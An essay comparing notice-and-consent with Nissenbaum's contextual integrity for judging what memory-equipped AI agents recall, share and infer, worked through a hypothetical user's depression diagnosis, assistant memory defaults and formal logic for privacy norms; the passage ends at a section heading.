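# Judging what AI agents remember, share and infer: contextual integrity compared with consent

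## What does an agent with memory keep, and what should a good privacy standard do?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for someone, such as writing documents, searching the web, sending messages and making bookings. The main consumer assistants now have persistent memory, which means they store information outside the current conversation and can use it in later ones. This saves people from explaining themselves each time. But an assistant can also take something a person said once, for one purpose, and use it months later in a task where it doesn't belong, or reveal it to someone the person would never have told.

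There are two competing standards for when this is acceptable. Under notice-and-consent, a company may use personal data if it told the person what it would do and the person agreed, so the same use can be fine for one customer and wrong for another. Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, an information flow is acceptable if it fits the norms of the social setting it belongs to. An information flow is a type of information about someone passing from a sender to a recipient under some condition. For example, a diagnosis passing from patient to doctor fits the norms of medicine, but the patient's software sending it to a hiring manager does not.

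The running example is an invented user, Ana, who tells her agent that she is in treatment for depression. Later she asks it to write a job application, book travel and plan her week. She would probably be glad if the weekly plan left room for therapy, but appalled if the application mentioned it. Her wishes are less clear for travel. She might welcome a later flight, but probably not a note to the hotel explaining why she needs a quiet room.

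### How a remark becomes a memory

The language model itself does not remember Ana. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, separate three things that people group together as memory: what a model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters; its context, the text available to it during the current interaction; and whatever the application around the model keeps for later. Ana's remark does not change the parameters. If the agent seems to remember her next week, it is because the application has given the model some notes along with her new request.

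*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop of capture, storage, retrieval and maintenance. Ana's remark would pass through this loop roughly as follows.

The application saves her message in her chat history, normally word for word. Google keeps saved chats with its assistant Gemini for 18 months by default (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). A model then reads the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping, perhaps "Ana is in treatment for depression; mornings are hard". This note is a derived record, which is anything the system makes from her words, whether a summary, a numerical code or a guess.

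Products differ in when they write these notes. Anthropic's assistant Claude writes them during the chat. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that goes through many past conversations and keeps revising an overall picture of the user, without the user asking it to remember anything. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip. The current one also picks up what OpenAI calls implicit preferences, so a user who mentions living near San Francisco later gets more local suggestions.

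The system has to index a note to find it again. Many systems use an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows, which is close to 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are mostly unrelated. In Rijo's example, a search for "budget pacing" finds a note about "daily spend limits", although the two phrases share no words.

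Weeks later Ana asks for help explaining a gap in her CV. The system turns her request into numbers as well and looks for the nearest notes. Some designs also use other measures. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 experiment with 25 simulated characters that Rijo recounts, scored each stored observation on recency, importance and relevance. None of these measures whether a note is appropriate to use for the task. Depression is relevant to a gap in a CV in the sense that an embedding captures, and a diagnosis would presumably score high on importance too.

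The system now copies the best matches into the model's context, next to the request. In a harmless example from Loomba and Leong, someone asks for dinner recommendations and the system fetches an old note about a gluten allergy that the person didn't mention. The risks are greater with agents because notes can affect what they do as well as what they say. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a stored preference can silently determine the settings an agent passes to another program. Ana's agent, for example, might search only for flights after eleven, and she might never learn why.

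The last stage is upkeep, in which the system merges notes, drops stale ones and revises others. In OpenAI's example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. By this stage Ana's one sentence may exist as a chat message, a note, an embedding and a line in a summary, which makes it harder to delete. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that the literature focuses more on how systems accumulate and retrieve stored information than on how they govern or discard it.

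### What the main assistants do by default

Claude's memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default on business plans, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google also turned on the equivalent Gemini setting, since renamed Memory, by default when it brought the setting to all users in Canada. In the EU and the UK, Google's privacy notice names consent as the legal basis for Memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* does not give the default for personal accounts, but it lists what memory can draw on once it is on: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Gemini can draw on Gmail or Photos for personalisation only if users opt in.

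Different products would treat Ana's remark differently. By default, Claude does not save information about health, religious belief, politics and similar subjects to memory. The first time it leaves something out for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user switch these topics on. Even then, it does not save some information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in Memory if the user shares it, and Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its answers. Both suggest a temporary chat for users who don't want this.

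With the defaults in place, Ana's depression should stay out of Claude's memory, but it could enter memory in the other two. Claude's protection covers only memory, not her chat history. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a separate feature, on by default for paying users once they have it, that lets Claude search old conversations when asked. A note like "keep Thursdays at four free for Dr Ruiz" might also get into memory as ordinary scheduling. And a single switch controls everything the default keeps out. Anthropic suggests that someone might turn it on so that Claude can take a gluten allergy into account when suggesting recipes. If Ana turns it on for her allergy, she also lets in her depression, unless she deletes that entry by hand.

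All three companies let people see what the assistant has stored. Claude lists its notes as short files, one per topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. Gemini gained something similar in November 2026, a summary that sorts details under headings such as relationships and work. Google officially limits it to paying adults in the US, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it worked on a free account outside the US. ChatGPT's summary is high-level, and OpenAI says it leaves things out.

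The controls for limiting memory are easy to misread. Claude offers a pause, which keeps the existing notes without using them, and a reset, which deletes them. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the topic come up less but doesn't delete the source. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but it can still read old ones unless the user picks the unpersonalised version at the start.

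Nearly all of these controls determine whether the assistant may remember and what kinds of things it may remember. Few control where a fact goes next. Projects, which are folders of related chats, come closest because Claude gives each one a separate memory. Ana could keep her job hunt in one project and talk about her health outside it. That would work fairly well for the application if she thought of it before she started.

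### Recalling, sharing and inferring

An agent with memory stores, shares and infers information, and each of these activities needs to be judged separately because a rule can handle one well but give no useful guidance on another.

Recalling means using a stored fact in a later task for the same person. In OpenAI's own example, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and the answer with memory favours wildlife, hotels with strong air conditioning and restaurants with proper tables, all based on earlier chats. An agent could recall Ana's depression in the same way as a dislike of cramped seating, but a travel plan that opens with remarks on her mood could be unwelcome even if nobody else ever reads it. A privacy standard that covers only leaks would miss this problem.

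Sharing is the passing of a fact to another person, company or agent. Some tasks require it, since no airline will issue a ticket without a name. Google tells users that Gemini will share necessary information with other services and third parties to complete a task, including information they may find sensitive. It also warns that Gemini can mistakenly share data in unexpected ways. Recalling a fact can also lead to sharing it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as location and diet, to word a web search. If Ana's agent searched for "quiet hotels for people with depression" on an outside service, it would share her diagnosis with that service, even though the search looked like private research.

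An agent infers when it concludes something that nobody told it. If Ana had never mentioned her depression, the agent might still infer it from her standing Thursday appointment, a reminder to collect a prescription and a run of messages sent at four in the morning. If the inference is right, it exposes something she chose not to say. Inferences can also be wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake, and the system then infers that the user is no longer allergic. Once saved, such a mistake quietly shapes later advice. They add that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so a company cannot assume that its system's guesses are exempt.

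Agents often infer, remember and share information in sequence. An agent could infer from Ana's calendar that she is depressed, recall this while drafting her application and share it by sending the application. Someone who thinks privacy is about disclosure will say the sharing was wrong, and someone who objects to profiling will say the inference was.

### Five tests

Comparing the two standards requires criteria that do not favor either one from the start. These five seem fair, though some of them conflict with each other.

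1. The standard should cover people who never agreed to anything. Ana's memory will be full of other people. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, and Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, presents a tool for moving memories from a rival assistant into Gemini, down to a sibling's name. If Ana mentions that her sister has also had depression, the sister has something at stake and no settings menu.

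2. It should match what people judge appropriate. A gluten allergy and depression are both facts about health, but most people would presumably feel differently about an agent raising them with a restaurant. A standard that cannot tell them apart will either permit flows that people find outrageous or block ones they want. This is partly an empirical matter, and surveys can measure it.

3. A machine should be able to apply it reliably. No lawyer sits between the retrieval of a note and the agent's reply, so the software has to decide, over and over, and it can err by revealing too much or too little. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, a set of benchmarks for memory systems, observe that a system which stores nothing never surfaces anything prohibited and is also no use to anyone. When they added rules about what the system may recall, inappropriate disclosure could fall, at a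 cost in helpfulness. Consent has a head start here, because any program can read the position of a switch.

4. It should leave room for individual choice. One person in Ana's position wants the agent to take her depression into account everywhere; another never wants to hear of it again. Goel and colleagues define privacy as contextual integrity but then add a separate requirement, user sovereignty, under which a policy the user has set overrides the default norms. That is sensible for Ana's own diagnosis. It is much less obviously right for her sister's, where Ana's choice and the sister's interests may conflict.

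5. The provider should not be able to bend it easily. The company writes the notice, picks the default and decides which topics count as sensitive, and it can change all of these. In October 2026 Google's privacy notice gave 72 hours as the time it keeps Gemini chats when the user has history switched off. By mid-November, as McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reports, the figure was about two months, in the same update that lets people keep their history while opting out of training. The thing to check is whether a company could make a forbidden use permissible by rewording a page or moving a switch, while Ana's diagnosis goes to exactly the same places as before. Norms are open to pressure as well: if enough assistants start volunteering health details to employers, somebody will argue that this is now what people expect.

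## What does notice-and-consent require, and where does it fail for agents that remember?

The basic argument for consent is that people should decide what happens to information about them. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls consent "moral magic" because it can make a wrong act acceptable without changing anything else about it. An invitation, for example, turns a trespass into a dinner party. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) applies the phrase to privacy law. An assistant that went through Ana's health notes uninvited would be snooping, but it could properly read them if she had asked it to plan her week around her depression.

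Consent also lets people make different choices about their data without anyone having to decide who is right. Solove, one of consent's harshest critics, points out that some people are happy to trade their data for discounts, or to let an app track them in return for something useful. A law that settled every case in advance would have to overrule either them or the people who would refuse.

Unlike a social norm, consent also leaves a record. A company can produce the wording, the date and the click, and a court can check them. Regulators can also hold companies to their privacy notices. In the late 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission began bringing cases against companies that broke the promises in them.

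### What counts as consent

American and European law define consent differently. Under the usual American approach, people count as having consented if a company posts a notice and they keep using the service or fail to opt out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to actively agree, for example by ticking a box, and their consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

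Consent is freely given if Ana could refuse, or change her mind later, without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, presumes that consent is not free when a company makes a service conditional on data the service doesn't need. It also says that employers can rarely rely on their staff's consent, because of the imbalance of power. So if Ana's employer told her to use an agent with memory, her agreement probably wouldn't count as freely given.

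Specific consent means a separate yes for each purpose. For her consent to be informed, Ana must know at least who controls the data, what type of data it is, what the company wants it for, that she can withdraw consent, and whether the data will be used for automated decisions. Solove objects that this list omits how likely the processing is to harm her, which is what she most needs to know. Consent must also be unambiguous, which rules out silence, so a memory setting that is on by default would not by itself amount to consent.

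Using Ana's data without her consent might still be lawful. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and the most common one, according to Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*. The other five are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of a company or third party where the person's own interests don't override them. An airline doesn't need Ana's consent to put her name on a ticket she has bought, since the contract covers it. Her diagnosis is health data, which the GDPR bans processing unless a further exception also applies. For a consumer assistant, the obvious exception is her explicit consent, so the assistant depends most on consent when it handles information where a mistake would hurt her most.

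### The older criticism

Consent can justify a use of personal data only if the person has read the terms, understood them, been able to judge the possible consequences, and had a real chance to refuse. Critics have challenged all of these assumptions.

In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out what it would cost Americans to read everything they supposedly agree to. They took the policies of 75 popular websites, assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and got an average of ten minutes per policy. From audience data they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Multiplying the two gives about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent roughly 72 minutes a day online. They then priced the time at twice the average wage for reading at work and a quarter of it for reading at home, which came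 to $3,534 per person and $781 billion for the country. American online advertising was worth about $21 billion in 2007. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but the dollar figures only work with 244.)

This estimate assumes that people read every policy word for word once a year, which nobody does. It falls to 154 hours if they only skim for the answer to one simple question. Even half the original estimate would be an absurd amount of reading, and policies have since got longer. But reading time is also the part of the criticism that AI changes most, because a language model can read a policy in seconds and answer questions about it. Reading time alone therefore no longer seems a good reason to give up on consent.

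Getting people to understand privacy notices is a harder problem. Solove cites an experiment by Omri Ben-Shahar's team in which simplifying the notices made essentially no difference to what people understood or were willing to disclose. In a Pew survey, 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential. Notices short enough to keep people reading leave out details that matter. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, admits that he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

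The possible consequences of consenting are harder still to judge. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) uses "privacy self-management" to mean giving people rights and leaving them to weigh the costs and benefits. Solove argues that too many organisations hold data for anyone to do this with each of them, and that much of the harm comes from combining data over time. Ana might reasonably agree to share her calendar, and on another day her reminders, without noticing what the two reveal together. A hundred disclosures form 4,950 pairs, and a person who weighs each disclosure separately doesn't consider any of those pairs.

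Often the only way to refuse consent is to go without the service. Solove cites a review of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally, so users are agreeing to almost any terms the site later sets. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that consent claims to empower individuals while shifting the work of finding out, deciding and living with bad results from companies to them.

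Solove would still keep consent, because rules limiting what people may agree to would take away even more of their freedom. He calls this bind the consent dilemma. He also doubts that stricter opt-in rules would help much, since a clearer yes can make companies feel entitled to do more with the data. In 2024 he proposed acknowledging that most privacy consent is "murky" and letting it permit less. A click would give a company a weak licence to use data. Regulators could overturn that licence, and the company would owe the person certain duties whatever they had clicked.

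### What agents add

Agents with memory cause problems that would remain even if Ana read and understood every word of the notice, though a defender of consent could answer much of the criticism above by asking for better notices and fairer choices.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty experts from universities, companies and government who met for three days in March 2026 to discuss where AI agents would strain security and privacy. They used horizon scanning, a structured way of brainstorming about future problems, so their conclusions are informed opinion, not measurements of how often anything goes wrong. Their central point about consent is that people normally give it once, for one action, and the permission ends when the action is complete. But an agent given a single instruction may take many actions, involving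 several companies and other agents, while the user is doing something else.

In one example, an agent trying to book a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first provider still has the address.

Suppose Ana asks for a quiet table for herself and her sister on Friday. Her agent looks in its memory and finds her phone number, her address, her gluten allergy and a note that crowded rooms make her anxious. It sends all of this to three restaurants in turn. The first is full, the second doesn't reply in time, and the third says yes. Ana sees one confirmation, but all three restaurants and any booking platforms they use now hold her details, though only one of them accepted her booking. If each request has a one-in-three chance of success, an agent that tries restaurants one at a time will contact three on average.

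Ana asked for the booking, and she may have accepted a notice like Google's about sharing necessary information. Her consent could be read broadly, to cover all three disclosures, or narrowly, to cover only the one that worked, which nobody could have identified in advance.

The agent may simply be badly designed. Where restaurants allow it, a better one would search for free tables using only a date and party size, and send Ana's name once it had found one. It would mention the gluten and leave out the anxiety. But this improvement comes from a rule about which facts a restaurant needs and when, and asking Ana more questions would not have supplied that rule.

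Memory adds a problem of timing. When Ana mentions her depression, neither she nor the company can know what she will ask for in six months. Jenkins and colleagues warn that as an agent accumulates information, its later use becomes less closely tied to the reason for collecting it. The agent may also change. Kochar and colleagues built a prototype of a productivity assistant whose user agrees to file access and web search at sign-up. Six months later, an update adds a tool for sending email and another that tracks the user's behaviour in the background. Without a check, both tools are available immediately, as if the user had already agreed to them.

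American law has tried long-lasting consent on a smaller scale. The Video Privacy Protection Act used to require a company to get a customer's consent at the time it wanted to disclose what they had watched. After lobbying by Netflix, Congress allowed one consent to cover everything for two years. The law professor William McGeveran, whom Solove cites, argues that people then disclose more than they expect, because someone who agrees to share their viewing in general may not think of the one film they would rather keep private. Agreeing to let an assistant remember useful things is similar but covers a person's whole life.

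The GDPR's conditions for consent are hard to meet in practice. If Ana agrees to something as broad as "personalise my experience", her consent is not very specific, but if the agent asks about every new use, she will stop reading the questions. Jenkins and colleagues point out that cookie banners mostly taught people to click out of habit.

Nobody asked Ana's sister for her consent. The Valencia experts wondered whose consent should govern an agent's effects on people who have never dealt with it. Better notices wouldn't settle this, because the sister will never see one. To get her permission to store a note about her depression, the company would have to contact her, which would reveal that Ana had talked about it. The problem gets worse when the agent has inferred the fact about her.

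### Can consent be repaired?

In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) accept that existing consent is an illusion and want to make it real. Under their standard, "demonstrably informed consent", a company could rely on a person's consent only if it had reliable evidence that the person understood the consequential terms. Companies already test understanding in online ethics training, and the paper's preliminary experiments suggest that the same method is feasible for consent.

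A short quiz could work well when people decide whether to switch memory on. Before Ana let her assistant save sensitive topics because of her allergy, she would have to answer whether it could now save notes on her mental health too. If she got it wrong, she would learn that the setting covers more than her allergy. But a company can test people only on the uses it already has in mind, and nobody would take a quiz before every restaurant booking.

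#### Signals that carry a preference

Another approach is for software to send the person's choices automatically. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, a 2002 web standard, let sites describe their practices in a form that browsers could read, and Do Not Track let browsers signal that the user did not want to be followed. Both failed, which Kochar and colleagues attribute to a lack of enforcement. Global Privacy Control, a newer signal, communicates that sites should not sell or share the user's personal information. California law backs it, and from 2027 every browser will have to include it. At least 385,000 websites have implemented it, according to IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*.

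Europe has found this harder. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a signal that would let people accept or refuse with a single click. A company would then have to wait six months before asking again. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission expected the proposal to save businesses €820 million. In June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member states, dropped the proposal from its negotiating position after what IAPP describes as intense lobbying by media and advertising groups. The European Parliament had not yet taken a position, according to the privacy campaigners noyb.

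Agents have no standard signal for privacy preferences yet. The two dominant protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Kochar and colleagues found no field for privacy preferences in either, so they put a signal into a general-purpose field and built eight prototypes around it. In one, a user plans a trip to Japan. Turning the preferences on didn't change the itinerary, and the system kept nothing about the trip after the conversation. That is encouraging, but it is not a hard test because the people proposing the idea wrote the demonstration. The result was less encouraging in another prototype, where an agent researched a phone across eight publishers. The publishers that honoured the signal stopped logging the agent's visits, but the AI provider's own log of those visits hardly changed.

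Commercial products lag behind the prototypes. In October 2026 the same researchers audited the documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies. Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied let users opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising, and only 6 of the 30 let users opt out of human review of their data. Companies documented the default for just 40% of the settings and actions. The audit covered only documentation, so it can't show whether the controls work.

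Even a signal that everyone obeyed would have to be fairly crude. A single yes or no can express "Don't sell my data" but not "Tell restaurants about the gluten but keep the anxiety to yourself, unless I'm booking for a big group." Solove notes more generally that refusing everything is easy to automate, while weighing risks against benefits is hard. Kochar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by changing the default, so that an agent may use data only as far as the user's task requires and needs consent for anything beyond that. This default is sensible, but it limits what the agent may do before anyone has expressed a preference, and someone still has to determine what booking a table requires.

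#### An agent that answers for the user

If Ana has no time for consent requests, a second agent could handle them for her. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes one that answers routine requests according to the user's privacy profile, makes its reasons available for review, and passes unclear or risky cases to the user. It might accept analytics cookies on news sites for someone unconcerned about privacy, but it would reject all third-party tracking for someone strict.

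This would largely solve the reading problem. The rest is less certain, because the proposal is untested and Freiberger acknowledges its difficulties. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, and a general profile filled in months ago may not be. Freiberger would therefore have the person review important decisions, with the guardian as an aid and never a legal stand-in. The guardian could also misread a policy, and it is unclear who would then be responsible. A vendor with a stake in the answers could influence them, which would be a particular worry if the company behind Ana's assistant also supplied her guardian. To protect Ana's secrets, the guardian would also need to know a good deal about what she wants to hide. Freiberger would keep that profile on the user's own device and store only general patterns.

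The guardian also can't find out about uses that nobody has thought of yet, even though it can read a policy faster than Ana can.

#### Asking only when it matters

The most practical fix is to ask for consent rarely. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and check only before doing something unexpected. For the most sensitive steps, fixed code could block the action until the user proves their identity, so that a careless tap on "yes" would not be enough.

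Kochar and colleagues tried a version of this with a weekend trip. The agent had to find flights, reserve a hotel room, pay for a non-refundable ticket and give the airline the user's passport details, while the platform itself added fare tracking and a newsletter. Under the platform's default settings, four of the six actions went ahead without the user's approval. Under the user's preferences, the agent asked before doing anything the user had not explicitly allowed, and did not act if the user wasn't there to answer.

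This suits payments and passports, where the step is plainly serious and hard to undo. It suits Ana's depression less well, because her riskiest disclosures can look trivial. Nobody would list a request for a quiet room or a search for flights after eleven as a dangerous action. Jenkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent suggests going for a run, the user declines, and the agent may have learned something about the user's physical state. They leave open where the threshold for asking should be. A low threshold would bring back constant prompts like cookie banners, while a high one would let the agent send the note to the hotel without asking. To set the threshold well, the agent must already be able to tell an ordinary disclosure from an inappropriate one, which is the judgment that consent was supposed to make unnecessary.

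Solove's duties would make the company responsible for this judgment. It would have to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risk. The company could then be at fault if Ana's agent told a hotel about her depression, even if she had agreed to "sharing with travel partners". But to enforce the duty to respect expectations, a regulator would have to establish what people reasonably expect from a kind of assistant that hardly existed three years ago.

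## How does contextual integrity decide whether a flow is appropriate?

AI assistants are too new for people to have settled expectations about them, but people have worked out over generations what a doctor may repeat and what an employer may ask. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from those older expectations. To judge what Ana's agent does with her diagnosis, we look at how people in medicine, hiring and travel already treat such facts and check whether the agent does the same.

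Contextual integrity came out of a puzzle about surveillance in public. American privacy policy had mostly relied on three principles: restraining government agents, protecting sensitive information and keeping intruders out of private places (Radics, 2009, *Privacy in Context*, lecture slides). If a shop films everyone who walks past and keeps the recordings for years, it breaks none of these principles, because the shop isn't the government, the pavement isn't private and what people wear in the street isn't sensitive information. Yet many people would object. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argued that their objections would be justified because even a public street has norms about what others may collect and pass on.

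The 2004 article divides these norms into two kinds. Norms of appropriateness cover what information may come up at all. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go afterwards. Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different goods belong to different spheres of life, each with its own reasons for distributing them. Money shouldn't buy a court verdict, and by the same reasoning a diagnosis given for treatment shouldn't decide who gets a job.

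Nissenbaum argues that people mostly care that information flows appropriately, and denies that privacy is a right to control information about oneself or keep it from others (*Privacy in Context*, 2010, in passages collected by Internet2, an American research network). A system can therefore fail by withholding information as well as by leaking it. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), a design for controlling which documents a language model may fetch, also treats it as a breach of the norms to refuse someone information they ought to receive.

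### The five parts of a flow

In later versions of the theory, a full description of a flow has five parts. The subject is the person the information is about. The sender passes it on and the recipient gets it. The information type is the kind of fact, such as a diagnosis or a home address. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, for example in confidence, for payment, or because a court ordered it.

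Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, gives an example in which only some of these parts change. Patients expect doctors to keep medical information confidential but accept that a doctor may share it with a specialist as needed. They would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold it to a marketing company. The two cases differ only in who receives the information and on what terms.

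These descriptions identify people by their roles. In *GoldCoin*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a Mr Smith who may be a doctor at work, a customer in a supermarket and a father at home. People expect different things of him in each place. A role belongs to a context, such as healthcare or education, and every context has a purpose. According to *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), the norms of a context serve its purpose by balancing the aims of the people in it. In medicine, the purpose might be a healthy population, and the people include doctors, patients and insurers.

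A rule that leaves out some parts of a flow will usually give wrong answers in some cases. The default that keeps health topics out of Claude's memory specifies only an information type, so it treats a note for Ana's doctor the same as a note for her employer. A privacy notice that allows sharing with "trusted partners" specifies only a recipient, and only vaguely.

### From description to verdict

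The 2011 essay sets out a procedure for judging a new practice. The steps are to find the context, spell out its entrenched norms (those already settled in practice), identify the flows that disrupt these norms, and evaluate those flows.

If all five parts of a flow match an established norm, the flow usually needs no further evaluation. If any part differs, the new flow is presumed inappropriate. Nissenbaum favors established norms because they have had a long time to adjust to the competing interests of the people who live with them, while a flow created by a company's new feature has not.

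The presumption in favor of the old norm can be overturned. The first step is to compare who gains and who loses under the old norm and the new flow, and how well each serves broader values. Radics lists these values as autonomy and freedom, important human relationships, democracy, preventing harm, and limiting inequalities of information. The second step is to ask which better serves the purpose of the context. If the new flow does better on these counts, the norm should change.

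Some activities have no obvious precedent, and for these Nissenbaum would look for something with a similar function. Using a search engine resembles doing research in a library, so search histories should be strictly confidential, and perhaps the company should delete them promptly, as many public libraries do with borrowing records. Filing taxes online produces data that the old rules never mentioned, but the reason for those rules still applies. In 1925 the US Treasury Secretary, Andrew Mellon, compared reporting one's income to confiding in a lawyer, since people tend to report it truthfully when they trust the government not to pass it on. When there isn't even a loose precedent, as with a politician's website that lets citizens reply, one derives a norm from the activity's purpose. The site is for frank discussion, so the campaign should not trade people's comments for money or favours,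 because people who expect that will be less frank.

An assistant with memory could resemble a secretary, a diary, a search engine or a confidant, and the choice affects the answer.

### Ana's diagnosis and three recipients

Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a first appointment with a new doctor and fill in the intake form. Sending her diagnosis and current treatment to a doctor who will treat her and keep them confidential fits the norms of medicine. Only the sender departs from those norms, because patients normally decide for themselves what to write on the form, and some wait until they trust the doctor. Including the diagnosis serves the purpose of medicine, since the doctor should know what she is taking before prescribing anything else. Letting Ana see the form first respects her autonomy. If the agent drafts the form and she approves it, the flow meets both concerns and is appropriate.

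The job application is easier to judge. *The Logic of Privacy*, an article from *The Economist*, uses a similar case as its example of a violation, in which a psychiatrist tells the personnel department about a consultation. Ana's diagnosis has gone from people who use it to help her to people who could use it to reject her, and it is no longer confidential. The presumption is against the flow, and little could overturn it. An employer has some interest in knowing who may need sick leave, but disclosure could keep Ana from getting the job, it would add to what the company knows about her while she knows little about the company, and people who heard of such cases would be slower to seek treatment. A diagnosis is also a poor guide to whether she can do the work, which is what the employer is supposed to assess when hiring.

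Things would be different if Ana got the job and then told the personnel department herself, in confidence, because she wanted Thursday afternoons free for therapy. The employer and the diagnosis would be the same, but she would be choosing to share the information for her own purpose.

Passengers give airlines some health information, such as a nut allergy or the need for a wheelchair, when they want the crew to act on it. Anyone can book a seat on the later flight, the 11.40, without saying why, so sharing Ana's diagnosis wouldn't help her get there, and there is no reason to make an exception to the usual norm. If she wanted help on board in case of a panic attack, the norm about assistance would cover telling the airline what help she needs, and possibly why.

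These verdicts seem right, and general consent to "sharing necessary information" would not have produced them. But the airline verdict depends on knowing how people buy plane tickets. An agent would need that kind of practical knowledge for every setting it works in.

### A norm in symbols

Can a machine apply such norms? Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper Nissenbaum co-wrote with three computer scientists, expressed some of them in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added symbols for "at some earlier time" and "at some later time". One of their sources was the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an American law on financial privacy. It forbids a bank to disclose a customer's personal information unless the bank gives, or has given, the customer a notice. Zimmer (2007), in *Economist on Contextual Integrity*, reproduces a simplified version.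 With the roles written out, the norm looks roughly like this:

[inrole(p, bank) ∧ inrole(r, outside company) ∧ inrole(q, customer) ∧ send(p, r, m) ∧ contains(m, q, financial data)] → [◆ send(p, q, notice) ∨ ◇ send(p, q, notice)]

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too", ◆ means "at some earlier time" and ◇ means "at some later time". The formula means that if a bank sends an outside company a message containing a customer's financial data, then the bank has already sent that customer a notice or will send one later. It includes all five parts: the sender (the bank), the recipient (the outside company), the subject (the customer), the information type (financial data) and the transmission principle (notice, on the right-hand side).

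The formula also reveals a weakness that is easy to miss in the legal wording. "Later" has no deadline, so no record of past events can prove a breach, because a bank that has sent no notice might still send one. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, found that the 2006 logic tracked only the order of events, not the purpose of a disclosure. They needed clock time and purposes to write out two American privacy laws at length, since real laws contain phrases such as "within 30 days" and "for treatment".

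A context has many norms, so the logic also needs a way to combine them. A positive norm allows a flow if some condition holds, and a negative norm allows it only if some condition holds. A flow complies when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies:

(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ … ∧ Nₖ)

*Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) illustrates both kinds of norm with HIPAA, the American law on health records. A positive norm lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm requires the patient's authorisation before anyone uses or discloses psychotherapy notes, with some exceptions. So Ana's therapist couldn't send these notes to her new doctor just because the doctor is treating her.

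Writing norms down is easier than enforcing them. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), Barth and colleagues could state norms about every person and every message, but they could enforce only a simpler logic that lacks such general statements. Datta and colleagues later built a checker that covers much more. It marks each condition true, false or unknown, and a person decides the unknown ones. Conditions about purpose are always unknown, because a log can't show for certain why somebody sent a message. The checker could also list, before someone acts, what they still need to verify.

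These systems also need much to be defined in advance. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) notes that Barth and colleagues assume explicit norms, well-known contexts and a definite role for each participant, none of which social networks have. A long chat with an assistant is even less clearly defined, since Ana may go from her medication to her CV to a birthday present in ten minutes. Somebody also has to write detailed norms because, as Thornton and colleagues observe, HIPAA limits who may see a clinical record but doesn't necessarily settle which nurse in a clinic may open which patient's file.

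### Consent is one transmission principle among many

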